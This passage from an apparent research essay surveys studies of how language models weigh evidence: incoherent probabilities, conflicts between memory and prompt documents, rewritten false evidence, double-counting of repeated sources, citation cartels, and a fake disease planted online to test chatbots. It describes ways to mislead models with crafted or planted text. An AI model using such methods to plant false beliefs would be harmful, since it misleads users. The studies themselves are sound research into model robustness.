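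Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measured incoherence by how much money someone could make from it. A Dutch book is a set of bets that makes a profit whatever happens. By a theorem of the statistician Bruno de Finetti, one exists exactly when the probabilities behind the odds are incoherent. Andrews and Sarkar gave models 60 days of a stock's returns and asked for the probabilities of various returns on the next day. In one case, the answers were

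- between −1 and 0 standard deviations: 0.4000
- between 0 and 1: 0.3833
- between −1 and 1: 0.8167

The first two should add up to the third, 0.8167, but they come to only 0.7833. Suppose a trader bets one third of a dollar on each of the two narrow ranges at these prices and sells a bet of the same size on the wide one. The trader pays (0.4000 + 0.3833) / 3 = $0.261 and receives 0.8167 / 3 = $0.272. The payouts cancel whatever the stock does, so the trader is certain to make about 1.1 cents for each dollar staked.

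The measure of incoherence is the largest guaranteed profit per dollar. Across 15 models it ranged from 0.2 cents for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. Accuracy varied much less, with Brier scores (the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome) from 0.197 to 0.216. Still, the more coherent models were usually more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. This does not establish that coherence made them accurate, since a more capable model may be better at both. Some models also had training data from after the dates in question, which could have improved their accuracy scores.

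Andrews and Sarkar greatly changed the coherence of a model's answers without giving it better evidence about the stock. GPT-OSS-120B became much less coherent when the user mentioned a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. Even a remark about having had coffee that morning had a significant effect. When they asked about all 14 possible events in one prompt, the incoherence almost disappeared, presumably because the model could make its answers match. A real news headline about the company made the answers less coherent, although it might have contained useful information. As Andrews and Sarkar point out, a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent.

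Both tests detect errors that make a model's answers conflict, which only some implanted falsehoods do. The gravity model seems to have kept both laws, so asking about gravity in different ways should expose the conflict. The false Kansas story is internally consistent, so a coherence test would probably not detect it.

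## Agreeing documents in the prompt

A chatbot that reads documents before it answers can use both what it learned in training and what it finds in the prompt, and the two may disagree. For instance, a model may have learned that the capital of the Kingdom of France was Paris, and then read a passage that gives the capital as Néma, a town in Mauritania. Researchers call this a knowledge conflict.

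Believing the document is often reasonable. Suppose a question has two possible answers, the model is 70% confident in its own, and a document of this kind is nine times as likely to support the other answer if that answer is true as if it is false. After the model reads a document supporting the other answer, the odds of that answer are (0.3 / 0.7) × 9 ≈ 3.9 to 1, a probability of 79%. A model may therefore be right to give up its own answer after reading one coherent document, but it shouldn't grow more confident after reading another that it can tell is a copy.

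### Coherent passages and swapped names

Early experiments suggested that models rarely give up what they have learned. The researchers usually made the conflicting document by replacing a name in a true passage, which could produce text such as "London, USA's capital, has the Washington Monument". After reading this, ChatGPT still answered Washington, D.C. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, suspected that models were ignoring such passages because they were incoherent. They tested eight models, including ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2, in three steps:

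1. Ask the model a question without any documents, and have it write a passage supporting its answer.
2. Choose a different answer and have ChatGPT write a passage supporting that one from scratch.
3. Discard the question if either passage fails to support its answer, or if the model changes its answer after reading its own passage.

The models mostly kept their answers when they read passages with swapped names, but usually gave them up when they read newly written passages. When the prompt contained two passages that both supported the new answer, ChatGPT kept its original answer on 3.7% of questions about people, places and works, and GPT-4 did so on 8.9%.

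The two kinds of passage differed in apparent evidence as well as coherence. The one with the swapped name still mentions the Washington Monument, which points to the original answer. The newly written passage about Néma adds apparent evidence, including a royal palace and a listing on the French government's website. Switching was also not always an error, because GPT-4 answered only 50.8% of these questions correctly from memory and some of the new passages were true.

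Xie and colleagues also varied how many passages supported each side. These are the percentages of answers that matched the model's original one, leaving out answers of "uncertain":

| Passages supporting the original answer | 0 of 2 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.7 | 30.0 | 43.0 | 63.3 | 86.2 | 99.8 |
| GPT-4 | 8.9 | 50.3 | 65.4 | 75.4 | 91.0 | 99.8 |
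| Llama 2 70B | 3.0 | 21.6 | 58.4 | 62.9 | 72.9 | 96.0 |

Following the majority is sensible if the passages are independent, and nothing in the prompt showed that one program had written most of them. The increase from one of two passages to two of four is harder to justify, since equally good passages on opposite sides should cancel out. The researchers call this confirmation bias, although some of the added passages came from Wikipedia and may have been more convincing. The effect of order is more clearly a fault. PaLM 2 kept its original answer 38.6% of the time when the passage supporting it came first and 72.2% when the opposing passage came first.

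### Relevance and signs of quality

Real web pages that support different answers also differ in other ways. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, collected contentious yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and used Google to find pages on both sides. After filtering for one of their models, LLaMA-2 Chat, they had 238 questions and 2,208 paragraphs. They showed a model one paragraph from each side, in both orders, and told it to use only those paragraphs. A paragraph's win rate is the share of these pairings in which the model gave that paragraph's answer.

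Every model except GPT-4 more often gave the answer supported by the paragraph that resembled the question more closely. Readability and variety of vocabulary made no difference. The researchers then edited paragraphs and compared the effect of each edit with that of adding "Thanks for reading!" at the end. Adding scientific references or rewriting the text in a more objective tone had little effect or made the paragraph less convincing. Adding a first line that stated which question the text was about made it substantially more convincing, although that line contains no information about aspartame.

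The models' indifference to references is partly defensible, because they couldn't check the references, which another language model had added. Wan and colleagues had also left out web addresses and publication dates, which a careful reader would use to judge a source. But relevance, though a reason to read a page, is not a reason to believe it. When the researchers asked models to rate how convincing each paragraph was, the ratings had little connection with which paragraphs' answers the models adopted.

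### Evidence written to be hard to disprove

In *The Facade of Truth*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how far models believe false claims when the supporting evidence contains no obvious mistakes. They had GPT-4.1 distort each of a set of real news articles into a false claim, at three levels of difficulty. GPT-4.1 then drafted several pieces of supporting evidence, checked them for conflicts with well-known facts, and rewrote the drafts to remove the conflicts. This produced 4,800 false claims on eight subjects.

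The tests covered seven model configurations: GPT-5, GPT-3.5, Llama 3 8B, two sizes of Qwen2.5, and Qwen-turbo with and without reasoning. Each rated its belief in a claim from 1 (strongly disbelieve) to 5 (strongly believe). Averaged over all models and difficulties, three rounds of rewriting produced evidence that raised belief by 93.0%. These are some of the scores for the hardest claims:

| | No evidence | First drafts | After three rewrites | Rewritten, with a warning |
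|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.94 | 1.72 | 3.91 | 2.81 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.39 | 2.27 | 4.07 | 3.00 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2.56 | 2.68 | 3.85 | 2.99 |
| Qwen-turbo, with reasoning | 2.03 | 2.15 | 4.05 | 2.71 |

The first drafts made GPT-5 slightly more sceptical. Rewriting them to agree with well-known facts reversed the effect without giving the claims any real support. But a reader who doesn't know how the evidence was made has good reason to treat the two versions differently, since obvious mistakes suggest a bad source and the rewriting removed them. Human experts judged 89.5% of the evidence credible.

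Most of the effect also came from the first piece of evidence. One piece raised GPT-5's belief by 85.4%, and each further piece added less. The experiment therefore mainly measures how much the model trusts a plausible text, rather than the effect of agreement between texts.

Qwen-turbo's belief scores were 23.1% higher with reasoning turned on. The researchers suggest that reasoning models elaborate on whatever premises the prompt supplies. The false evidence also changed 29% of GPT-5's recommendations when users asked questions such as whether they needed a vaccination, often replacing cautious advice with riskier advice.

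The warnings came from a second model, which read each piece of evidence first and described the deceptive intent behind it. With warnings from GPT-4.1, belief fell by 31.8% on average, but GPT-4.1 had also written the evidence. With warnings from Qwen2.5-72B, it fell by only 11.0%. Even the better warnings left belief well above where it had been without any evidence. They still reduced belief more than the notices that Slocum and colleagues put on their training documents, which hardly affected belief in most claims.

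However, all the claims in the benchmark were false, so these results don't show whether the warnings would also lower belief in true ones. To check that a model can recognise deceptive intent, the researchers had GPT-5 classify the evidence. It identified about 99% as supporting the claim, but honest evidence also supports a claim, so this doesn't show that GPT-5 recognised deceptive intent.

### Whether models update by Bayes' theorem

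Another way to judge how models treat evidence is to compare their changes in belief with what their own probabilities imply. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, used conversations in which, for example, a speaker mentions liking authors who observe society and then names a favourite novelist. For two candidates c₁ and c₂ and a piece of evidence x, Bayes' theorem requires that

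log [P(c₁ | x) / P(c₂ | x)] − log [P(c₁) / P(c₂)] = log [P(x | c₁) / P(x | c₂)]

The left side is how far the evidence shifts the model's belief between Jane Austen and William Shakespeare. The right side is how far the evidence should shift it, given the probability the model assigns to the remark coming from an admirer of each writer. The researchers measured each probability separately and calculated the correlation between the two sides over 6,460 cases.

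The correlation was positive in every model and generally rose with model size, for example from 0.66 in the Llama model with 1 billion parameters to 0.74 in the one with 8 billion. But all the models changed their beliefs too little. The observed shift grew by only about 0.3 to 0.5 for each unit of expected shift. In the larger Llama model, where the figure was 0.457, evidence that should multiply the odds by 4 multiplied them by only 1.9. The cause is unclear, but it may have to do with the evidence phrases being much less probable than the names. The study covered only pretrained models with up to about 15 billion parameters.

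Arka Pal and colleagues reported in 2025 that after a model saw evidence, its stated probability could differ by up to 30% on average from the correct update of its earlier probability. The models they tested also often placed bets that conflicted with their own probabilities. Smolin and Wilder found that such inconsistencies are much rarer in the most capable models. An example is giving an event a 60% chance and then rejecting a bet on it at 2:1 odds. Long interactions may still make models less consistent. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) applied Imran and colleagues' measure to models playing games and found that the models' updates became less Bayesian as play went on.

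None of these tests can detect double counting. If a model treats ten copies of an essay as ten independent reports, its own probabilities will imply a huge increase in confidence, so it can follow Bayes' theorem perfectly and still end up far too confident.

### One source, repeated

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested directly whether models count copies. They gave 13 open models two tables of facts about a fictional person or thing that differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, and asked which detail was correct. Because the subjects were fictional, the models could rely only on the tables and the invented sources named above them. When sources of different types disagreed, 11 of the 13 models preferred government agencies and newspapers to private individuals and social media users.

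The researchers then set a government agency against social media users and presented the social media side in three ways:

| Social media side | Average change in preference, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two different users | 33.9 |
| Two identical tables from the same user | 30.0 |
| One table that names both users | 6.2 |

With two tables, every model preferred the social media answer, even when both tables came from the same user. With one table, the models stayed with the government's answer. A reader who counted sources would treat the first and third cases alike and ignore the repetition in the second. The models responded to how often the text appeared. By the witness model's standard, the 30-point change is excess belief, because the prompt shows that both tables have the same source.

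Telling the models to assess the sources and ignore simple repetition reduced the effect, but usually not enough to restore their original preferences. Finetuning worked better. Schuster and colleagues trained a small Gemma model to give the same answer probabilities with a repeated table as the original model gave without the repetition. This finetuning, combined with an instruction to consider credibility, reduced the effect of repetition by about 78% when a government agency disagreed with a social media user, although the training had used neither type of source. The models made forced choices without reasoning first, which may have made them more susceptible to repetition.

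Dividing a text into more pieces can have a similar effect. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, gave four small models the same 160 words from a single document, in the same order, either as one record or as four records of 40 words. Splitting the text raised the models' preference for the answer it supported by 10 to 33 percentage points. In seven of eight comparisons, this gain was larger than the gain from lengthening a single record from 40 words to 160. However, nothing in the prompt indicated that the four records came from one document, so a reader might reasonably take them for four sources.

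### When the prompt reveals the dependence

*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) reports that most models are at least somewhat sensitive to whether sources depend on one another. It also reports that claims about where evidence comes from change how much weight a model gives it, even when nothing confirms those claims.

A model may recognise that reports depend on one another without taking this into account. *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) tested 13 models on scenarios in which two sources disagreed, varying each source's record of reliability and whether the reports rested on independent evidence. GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Sol could both always identify the source with the better record. But when the researchers swapped the records, GPT-6 Sol switched sides every time, while GPT-5.4's choices changed by only 6.3 percentage points.

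The pattern for independence was the opposite. Changing it moved GPT-5.4's choices by 70.2 points, Claude Opus 4.7's by 55.0 and GPT-6 Sol's by 0.7. GPT-6 Sol may still be able to discount dependent reports. It had to choose a side, and if it always sided with the source that had the better record, changing independence could not have changed its choice.

Asking for probabilities avoids this problem. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, gave models artificial cases in which two sources each produced three reports about a hidden fact. Each report had a 65% chance of being correct. The correlation between reports from the same source ranged from 0, where they erred independently, to 1, where they always agreed. The prompt gave all these numbers and identified the source of each report, so the correct probability could be calculated exactly.

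The researchers calculated how much weight the models gave to three agreeing reports from one source:

| Correlation between reports from one source | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct weight, in independent reports | 3.00 | 1.70 | 1.27 | 1.00 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.91 | 2.64 | 2.18 | 2.91 |

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave answers within 0.001 of the correct probability in all but one or two of 2,976 cases. In a separate test, they treated verbatim copies and paraphrases of a report the same way.

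Haiku gave three perfectly correlated reports a combined weight of 2.91, almost as if they were independent. Starting from 50%, one report with 65% reliability supports a probability of 65%, and so do three copies of it, but Haiku's weight raises the probability to 86%. Copying explains only part of this error, because Haiku also gave too much weight to independent reports. Two older open models did worse, with weights of 3.4 and 5.5 for perfectly correlated reports. GPT-6 Luna gave reports too little weight and often repeated the initial probability.

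The difference may come from reasoning as much as from the models themselves. Opus and Sol could reason before answering, while Haiku and Luna had reasoning turned off. Haiku could still write out some working. In a follow-up whose prompt forbade this, its average output fell from 189 tokens to 15, and its nearly exact answers fell from 375 to 75 out of 998.

Shao and colleagues also told the models to use only the first report from each source. When the reports were perfectly correlated, this instruction reduced the mean squared distance between Haiku's answers and the correct probability from 0.031 to 0.001. When the reports were independent, it made Opus and Sol much less accurate because it led them to ignore good evidence. Reports that share a source can still contain separate information, so always counting them once is also a mistake.

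In another follow-up, the prompt described the degree of dependence in words instead of numbers. Opus then matched the exact answer in 319 of 998 cases and Sol in 435, whereas both had matched it in all 998 before. These differences aren't necessarily errors, because the models lacked information that the exact answer used. Both models still adjusted how much weight they gave agreeing reports based on how dependent the reports were.

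Even in that version, the models could see which reports shared a source. A chatbot searching the web usually has to work this out from the pages, some of which may have been planted to mislead it. Liu and colleagues prove that no method can do this from the text alone when the same text could have come from either one source or several.

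## Citation cartels and claims supported only by citation

Scientific authors usually state where they got a claim, which ought to make it easier to tell whether two papers share a source. A citation provides external support for a claim only if the cited paper contains evidence for it, such as an experiment, or leads, through its own citations, to a paper that does. If several papers cite one another for a claim that none of their authors tested, the citations only connect the papers to each other. Under BonJour's third criterion, those connections would make the whole set more coherent.

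### How to detect a citation cartel

Journals can raise each other's impact factors by citing one another. A journal's impact factor is the number of citations in one year to what it published in the previous two years, divided by the number of articles it published in those years. Impact factors influence hiring and funding, so editors have a reason to raise them. Georg Franck wrote about citation cartels in a 1999 essay in *Science*. In 2016, Fister, Fister and Perc defined a cartel as a group of authors who cite one another disproportionately more than they cite other groups working on the same subject. The comparison has to be within the same subject because specialists naturally cite each other.

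Kojaku, Livan and Masuda (2020), in *Detecting anomalous citation groups in journal networks*, apply this idea to journals. Their method, CIDRE, looks for donor journals, which give excessive citations, and recipient journals, which receive them:

1. For a given year, count the citations from each journal to every other journal's papers from the previous two years.
2. Sort the journals into blocks, which roughly correspond to research fields, by their citation patterns over two decades.
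3. Calculate how many citations from journal A to journal B to expect, given their sizes and fields: (citations A makes × citations B receives × citations from A's block to B's block) / (citations A's block makes × citations B's block receives).
4. Keep the link from A to B only if the actual number is too high to be chance, and if more than half of all A's citations to B are to papers from the previous two years.
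5. Give each journal a donor score, the share of the citations it makes that are excessive, and a recipient score, the share of the citations it receives that are excessive. Remove every journal that scores below 15% on both, recalculate the scores among those that remain, and repeat until no more drop out.
6. Treat the journals that are still connected as a group, and discard groups with fewer than 50 citations between members.

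Suppose journal A makes 300 citations and journal B receives 200. Both belong to a field whose journals make 20,000 citations and receive 20,000, of which 16,000 stay within the field. The expected number of citations from A to B is 300 × 200 × 16,000 / 20,000² = 2.4. If A cites B 60 times, A's donor score is 60 / 300 = 20% and B's recipient score is 60 / 200 = 30%, so both journals stay in the group.

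Kojaku and his co-authors applied CIDRE to 48,821 journals and found 184 groups between 2010 and 2019. They compared these with suspensions from *Journal Citation Reports*, Clarivate's annual journal ranking. CIDRE found 12 of the 22 suspended groups, 10 of them before their suspension. Standard methods for finding clusters in networks found none, since every research field forms a cluster.

Clarivate suppressed the 2017 impact factors of *Liver Cancer* and *Digestive Diseases* because of citation stacking, another name for this practice. In *Can open citation data detect citation stacking?*, Mohasel Arjomandi (2026) ran CIDRE on open citation data, and one of the groups it found for that year consisted of exactly these two journals.

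However, the method missed all 15 pairs of journals in the data that Clarivate had named for 2018 to 2023. Some publishers don't release their reference lists, which hides several donors. CIDRE can also miss large donors. If A in the example made 3,000 citations, 60 citations to B would still be excessive, but A's donor score would be only 2%. CIDRE would remove A, which would reduce B's score to zero and remove B too. This happened with the *Ukrainian Journal of Physical Optics*, whose recipient score for 2023 was 83%. Its donor, *Optik*, was so large that its donor score was only 5.7%. When Mohasel Arjomandi looked only at recipients, the test flagged 10 of 28 journals (36%) that Clarivate had listed for stacking, compared with 3.4% of journals overall.

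An excess of citations can also have an innocent cause. CIDRE flagged a group of crystallography journals, two of which had cited a single paper 594 times. The paper described commonly used software, and the journals required authors who used it to cite the paper.

A citation cartel makes a journal look more important, whatever its papers claim. A researcher has to trace the citations of a particular claim to find out how citation can make it look established.

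### A claim about a muscle disease

Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, traced the citations behind a claim about sporadic inclusion body myositis, a disease that weakens the muscles. The claim was that patients' muscle fibres produce beta amyloid, a protein best known for its role in Alzheimer's disease, and that this protein injures the fibres. At least 200 journal articles had presented the claim as likely or established, and it was guiding research and treatment trials.

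Greenberg searched PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, and found 766 English-language papers that might discuss the claim. Of these, 242 did. He extracted every relevant statement and its citations, and classified each citation as supportive, neutral or critical. He also sorted the papers into those with experimental data on the claim, reviews, experiments on cells and animals, and everything else. The resulting network contained 675 citations. A second investigator checked the extraction for 17% of the papers, including all those with data on the claim.

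He then identified the ten most authoritative papers with a method that search engines use to rank web pages. All ten endorsed the claim, but only four had tested it in patients' muscle. Those four came from one laboratory, and two of them probably reported mostly the same data without citing each other. None of the four counted how many fibres were affected, and their reagents could not reliably distinguish beta amyloid from the protein it is made from.

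Six other papers had data that weakened or contradicted the claim. In three of these, from independent laboratories, 28 of 35 patients had no affected fibres. The other seven had five or fewer, in tissue samples that typically contain thousands. Greenberg describes three kinds of distortion that kept such results from counting against the claim.

**Citation bias** is the systematic neglect of papers that conflict with a claim. Of the 214 citations to experimental data, 94% went to the four supportive papers and 6% to the six critical ones. The laboratory behind the supportive papers had also written two of the critical ones. It never cited one of them again, although it made 104 citations to other data on beta amyloid.

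**Amplification** is the growth of support through papers that contain no data on the claim. It can be measured by counting citation paths, which are chains of citations from one paper to another. If a review cites four experiments and 20 later papers cite the review, those 24 citations create 80 paths from the later papers to the experiments. Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations rose sevenfold, to 636, while supportive citation paths rose 777-fold, to 220,553. Four reviews by one research group lay on 95% of the paths in the network.

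**Invention** is the creation of facts through citation. One paper suggested that deposits of beta amyloid "may represent early changes" of the disease. A later paper cited it for the statement that the deposits come before other damage. Of the 37 citations that supported this idea about timing, nine led to papers that didn't discuss timing at all. Authors also cited conference abstracts as if they were full papers. (In a more extreme case of the same problem, a journal article cited a disease that someone had made up.)

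To test how much citation bias mattered, Greenberg simulated a network in which authors who supported the claim also cited the critical papers available at the time. In this simulation, five of the six critical papers became authorities. This shows that bias was enough to produce the one-sided authority, but the study did not test whether the claim is true. The study also covers only one claim, which Greenberg chose for its importance to patients, so it can't show how common such networks are.

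### Counting the evidence behind ten papers

This smaller invented network has the same features:

| Paper | Contents | Papers it cites for the claim | Citation paths to the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The experiment | None | – |
| 2 | Review | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | Animal model that assumes the claim | 1, 2 | 2 |
| 4 | Cell model that assumes the claim | 1, 2 | 2 |
| 5 | Review | 2, 3, 4 | 5 |
| 6 to 10 | Papers on other aspects of the disease | 1, 5 | 6 each |

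The ten papers contain 18 citations and 40 paths to the experiment, but only one piece of independent evidence. If only the first paper's authors examined the question, the other nine papers should not change the confidence a reader had after paper 1, just as copied testimony should not. If a separate laboratory repeated the experiment and published an eleventh paper, the number of papers would rise by a tenth, but the number of experiments would double.

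Experts' citations can be evidence that an experiment was sound if the experts examined it themselves. But several separate experiments with the same result are stronger evidence than a single experiment, even one that was certainly done well. Experts also often don't judge independently. Greenberg suggests that the myositis literature was an information cascade, in which people adopt the prevailing view instead of relying on their own knowledge.

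Authors can also hide that they relied on someone else's reading. *Detecting Invisible Triangular Citations in Biomedical Research Using a Dual-Threshold Framework* describes authors who learn about an original paper from an intermediate one but cite only the original. If this happened in papers 6 to 10, they would cite the experiment but not the review, and their authors would appear to have consulted the experiment independently.

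Papers from one laboratory often fall between copies and independent evidence. Shao and colleagues give a formula for reports whose errors are normally distributed, equally large on average, and correlated to a degree ρ. In that case, k reports are worth

k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

independent ones. If the errors in Greenberg's four supportive papers had a correlation of 0.8, for example, the four would be worth 4 / 3.4 = 1.18 independent papers. Nobody has measured that correlation, but shared reagents and overlapping data suggest that it was high.

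### Which papers models cite

Language models now help people write papers, and they tend to recommend work that is already well known. Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias*, warn that this could strengthen the Matthew effect, in which papers attract more citations because they are already well known. According to the summary in *Who Gets Cited?* (2025), the models strongly favoured highly cited papers, along with recent papers, short titles and prestigious venues.

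In a larger follow-up, *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?* (2025), researchers gave a model a published paper's title, authors, year, venue and abstract, and asked for relevant references. Mobini, Holst and colleagues, in *Structurally Human, Semantically Biased*, compared GPT-4o's reference lists for 10,000 papers with the human ones. The pattern of links among the listed papers was very similar in the two sets, but the papers' content differed detectably.

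*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) measured the preference for famous papers in ten models. Among references that existed, the median paper had between 359 and 1,132 citations, depending on the model, compared with 50 to 100 for papers in the same fields. Part of this gap may reflect memory, because famous papers appear more often in training text and a model is more likely to reproduce their details correctly. The comparison leaves out references that the model got wrong or made up.

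Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide the most relevant comparison with Greenberg's study in *Citing Less Critically*. They removed sentences containing citations from 1,746 papers on language technology and asked six models to write replacements with the same number of citations. The models saw the sentences on either side. Humans had criticised a paper or contrasted it with their own work in 19% of the original sentences, while the models did so in 11 to 17% of theirs. The models replaced critical sentences with supportive ones in 12.5 to 31.1% of cases, but replaced supportive sentences with critical ones in only 3.6 to 7.6%. Their preference for highly cited papers was strongest in supportive sentences, where one model chose papers with about 4.5 times as many citations as those the humans chose.

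Authors who accepted such suggestions would tend to add to both citation bias and amplification. But human authors cited themselves or a direct collaborator in 7 to 10% of cases, while the models suggested such citations in at most 1.6%. This would weaken one of the ways closed groups form. The study covered a single discipline, and a model that recommends a paper does not necessarily believe the paper's claims.

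### Retracted papers

A retraction should lower confidence in a paper, but the original text and the papers that cite it remain in circulation. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three open models without internet access the titles and abstracts of 161 high-profile retracted articles. In 82% (GPT OSS 120B), 84% (Gemma 3 27B) and 88% (DeepSeek R1 72B) of cases, the models wrongly answered that the article had not been retracted. Even when they were right, their reasons were often wrong.

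The models did have some relevant knowledge, since they very rarely made the opposite mistake. When shown the titles and abstracts of 34,070 articles that were still valid, they made only 28 false claims of retraction. Thelwall's test measures whether models recognise retractions, so it doesn't show how often they rely on retracted findings in their answers. A model with web search could find out an article's status if it looked it up.

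### Whether models notice a shared origin

In *LaunderBench*, Jiao, Liao and Sun (2026) tested whether models follow citations back to their origin. They gave twelve models sets of five web pages about invented subjects. In one set, every page gives 1204 as the founding year of a place called Veramoor, but the citations all lead back to an anonymous forum post whose author admits to guessing. Seven models presented claims of this kind as established in 29 to 96% of cases. The other five did so in at most 5% of cases, and still accepted most claims backed by independent primary records.

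A model could pass this test just by noticing the admission of guesswork. Jiao and colleagues therefore wrote all the pages in the same neutral way and changed only two citations, so that the pages led back either to one origin or to two independent ones. These are the numbers of claims, out of 100, that some of the models called established:

| Model | One shared origin | Two independent origins |
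|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 93 |
| o3 | 12 | 71 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53 | 62 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68 | 75 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89 | 100 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 |

Only the first three responded strongly to the citations. Sonnet and Haiku had almost never accepted the forum-style claims, so in that test they must have been responding mainly to the wording of the origin. But a model can become less confident and still call a claim established, so the other models may have responded more than their answers show.

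Some models recognized that sources shared an origin but didn't use that information. GPT-4o-mini still called 22 of 30 weakly supported claims established when given a map of the citations. It called none of them established when told what to conclude from the map. The six models that most often accepted such claims appealed to agreement between several sources in 79% of the answers that accepted one.

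GPT-5.5 did best with explicit citations but made the same kind of mistake with medical research. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) used real publications, including two papers from one trial of the migraine drug erenumab and a third from a separate trial. For each of three medical claims, GPT-5.5 identified the separate trial in all ten attempts. But when it was asked to combine the evidence in a new conversation, it counted the second paper from the same trial as independent corroboration in all five attempts.

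The model recognised exact repeats as duplicates. Two papers from one trial are harder to count correctly, because the later one may report something new, such as longer follow-up, without adding another trial. On two further claims, GPT-5.5 miscounted such papers in four attempts in five. When told to group papers by trial, it made no such errors and still counted the separate trial. The same instruction did not help two smaller models. The study shows that this failure occurs, but it tested too few medical claims to show how common it is.

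*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) found that two small models, Llama 3.2 and phi4, relied on the number of news reports even when told that the reports had the same source. Removing the copies would avoid the problem, but a detector based on text similarity never recognised an article as a copy if a language model had rewritten it.

### What remains untested

No study here shows that the way scientific papers cite one another makes a model trained on them believe a claim more strongly. The tests of shared origins put documents in the prompt rather than in the training data, and the studies of references measure which papers models recommend. Using Greenberg's citation network to predict what a model would believe is therefore speculative.

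Citation bias might mislead language models less than it misleads people. People often find papers by following references, so they may never see a paper that nobody cites, whereas pretraining includes every paper in the corpus, cited or not. A model trained on all 242 papers would have read the six critical ones too. Amplification might mislead models more than people, however, because each review adds another text that asserts the claim. Krestnikov's small models increasingly preferred a false rule as its share of the corpus grew. The citations themselves may add little beyond the assertions they accompany, since Slocum and colleagues found that quoting well-known institutions did not make models believe a claim more.

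An experiment could separate these effects by training copies of one model on different sets of synthetic papers about an invented claim. Each set would contain ten papers that assert the claim equally often:

| Set | Citations | Separate experiments |
|---|---|---|
| A | Nine papers cite only the experiment | 1 |
| B | The papers also cite one another, as in the network above | 1 |
| C | The same as B | 4, from different laboratories |

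If the model believed the claim more strongly after training on set B than on set A, the extra citations would be the cause, since both sets contain the same evidence. The citations would have to be bare reference numbers, because a phrase such as "as Smith proved" repeats the claim. If the model believed the claim no more strongly after training on set C than on set B, it would be ignoring the independent evidence in C. To test citation bias, researchers could add the same critical papers to every set and vary only whether the other papers cite them. They could also put the same papers in the original model's prompt to test whether it weighs citations differently when it reads them there than when it is trained on them.

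## False material planted on the web: an invented disease and the Pravda network

The tests of shared origins put invented pages directly in a model's prompt. Anyone can also publish such pages on the web, where they may reach a chatbot through its training data or a search. A Swedish researcher did this deliberately with a nonexistent disease, and a network of pro-Russian websites has done something similar with millions of articles. What either case shows about coherence depends on whether the model learned the claim in training or retrieved it, whether any available text contradicted it, and whether agreement among the pages mattered or only their presence.

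### An eye condition that nobody has

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, wanted to show her students how text from the web ends up in a chatbot's answers. Her team invented bixonimania, a condition in which blue light from screens supposedly makes the eyes sore and darkens the skin around them. The first of two blog posts about it appeared on 16 March 2024. Two preprints, which are papers that have not been peer reviewed, followed on 26 April and 6 May.

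In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström explains that she invented a university and a researcher because she expected AI systems to rank such sources highly. But the preprints also contained many signs that they were fake:

- The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates as "lying loser".
- Neither his university nor its home town, Nova City in California, exists.
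- The title of the second preprint describes a trial with an "r-BS design".
- The text states that the entire paper is made up, as are its 50 participants.
- The acknowledgements thank a professor at Starfleet Academy for the use of a laboratory on the USS Enterprise, and a foundation named after Sideshow Bob for funding.

Chris Stokel-Walker reported the results in *Nature* on 7 April 2026. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* summarises that report, including what three chatbots answered in April 2024:

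| Chatbot | Answer |
|---|---|
| Microsoft Copilot | Called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition" |
| Google Gemini | Attributed it to excessive exposure to blue light |
| ChatGPT | Advised users on whether their symptoms might mean they had it |

Some of the questions named bixonimania, while others only asked about discoloured eyelids and blue light. When Osmanovic Thunström described only symptoms, the first suggestions were ordinary conditions such as conjunctivitis and allergies. Bixonimania came up only after she had ruled out other conditions and mentioned spending a lot of time at a screen.

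The dates suggest that the chatbots found the disease by searching the web. The first preprint appeared only in the last days of April 2024 and the second came later, so the blog posts are the main possible source for answers from that month. Training and releasing a large model takes months, so it is very unlikely that three companies had already trained new models on text from March. Osmanovic Thunström largely uses the case to show how text gets into models through Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training. This may be right for later answers, since models released in 2025 could have learned the word in training, but the first answers are poor evidence for it.

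A chatbot can also make up an answer about a name it has never encountered, and Copilot's remark could describe almost any unfamiliar disease. To rule this out, a researcher could ask about a second invented disease that has no web pages. Gemini's mention of blue light is better evidence of a search, unless the question already included it.

Nothing else on the web contradicted the claim, because a search for a newly invented word can find only what its inventors wrote. The preprints did contradict themselves, but most of the April answers probably came before any preprint was available, so the preprints' jokes matter more for later answers. Even then, a chatbot that saw only a title and a summary in its search results would have missed most of the jokes.

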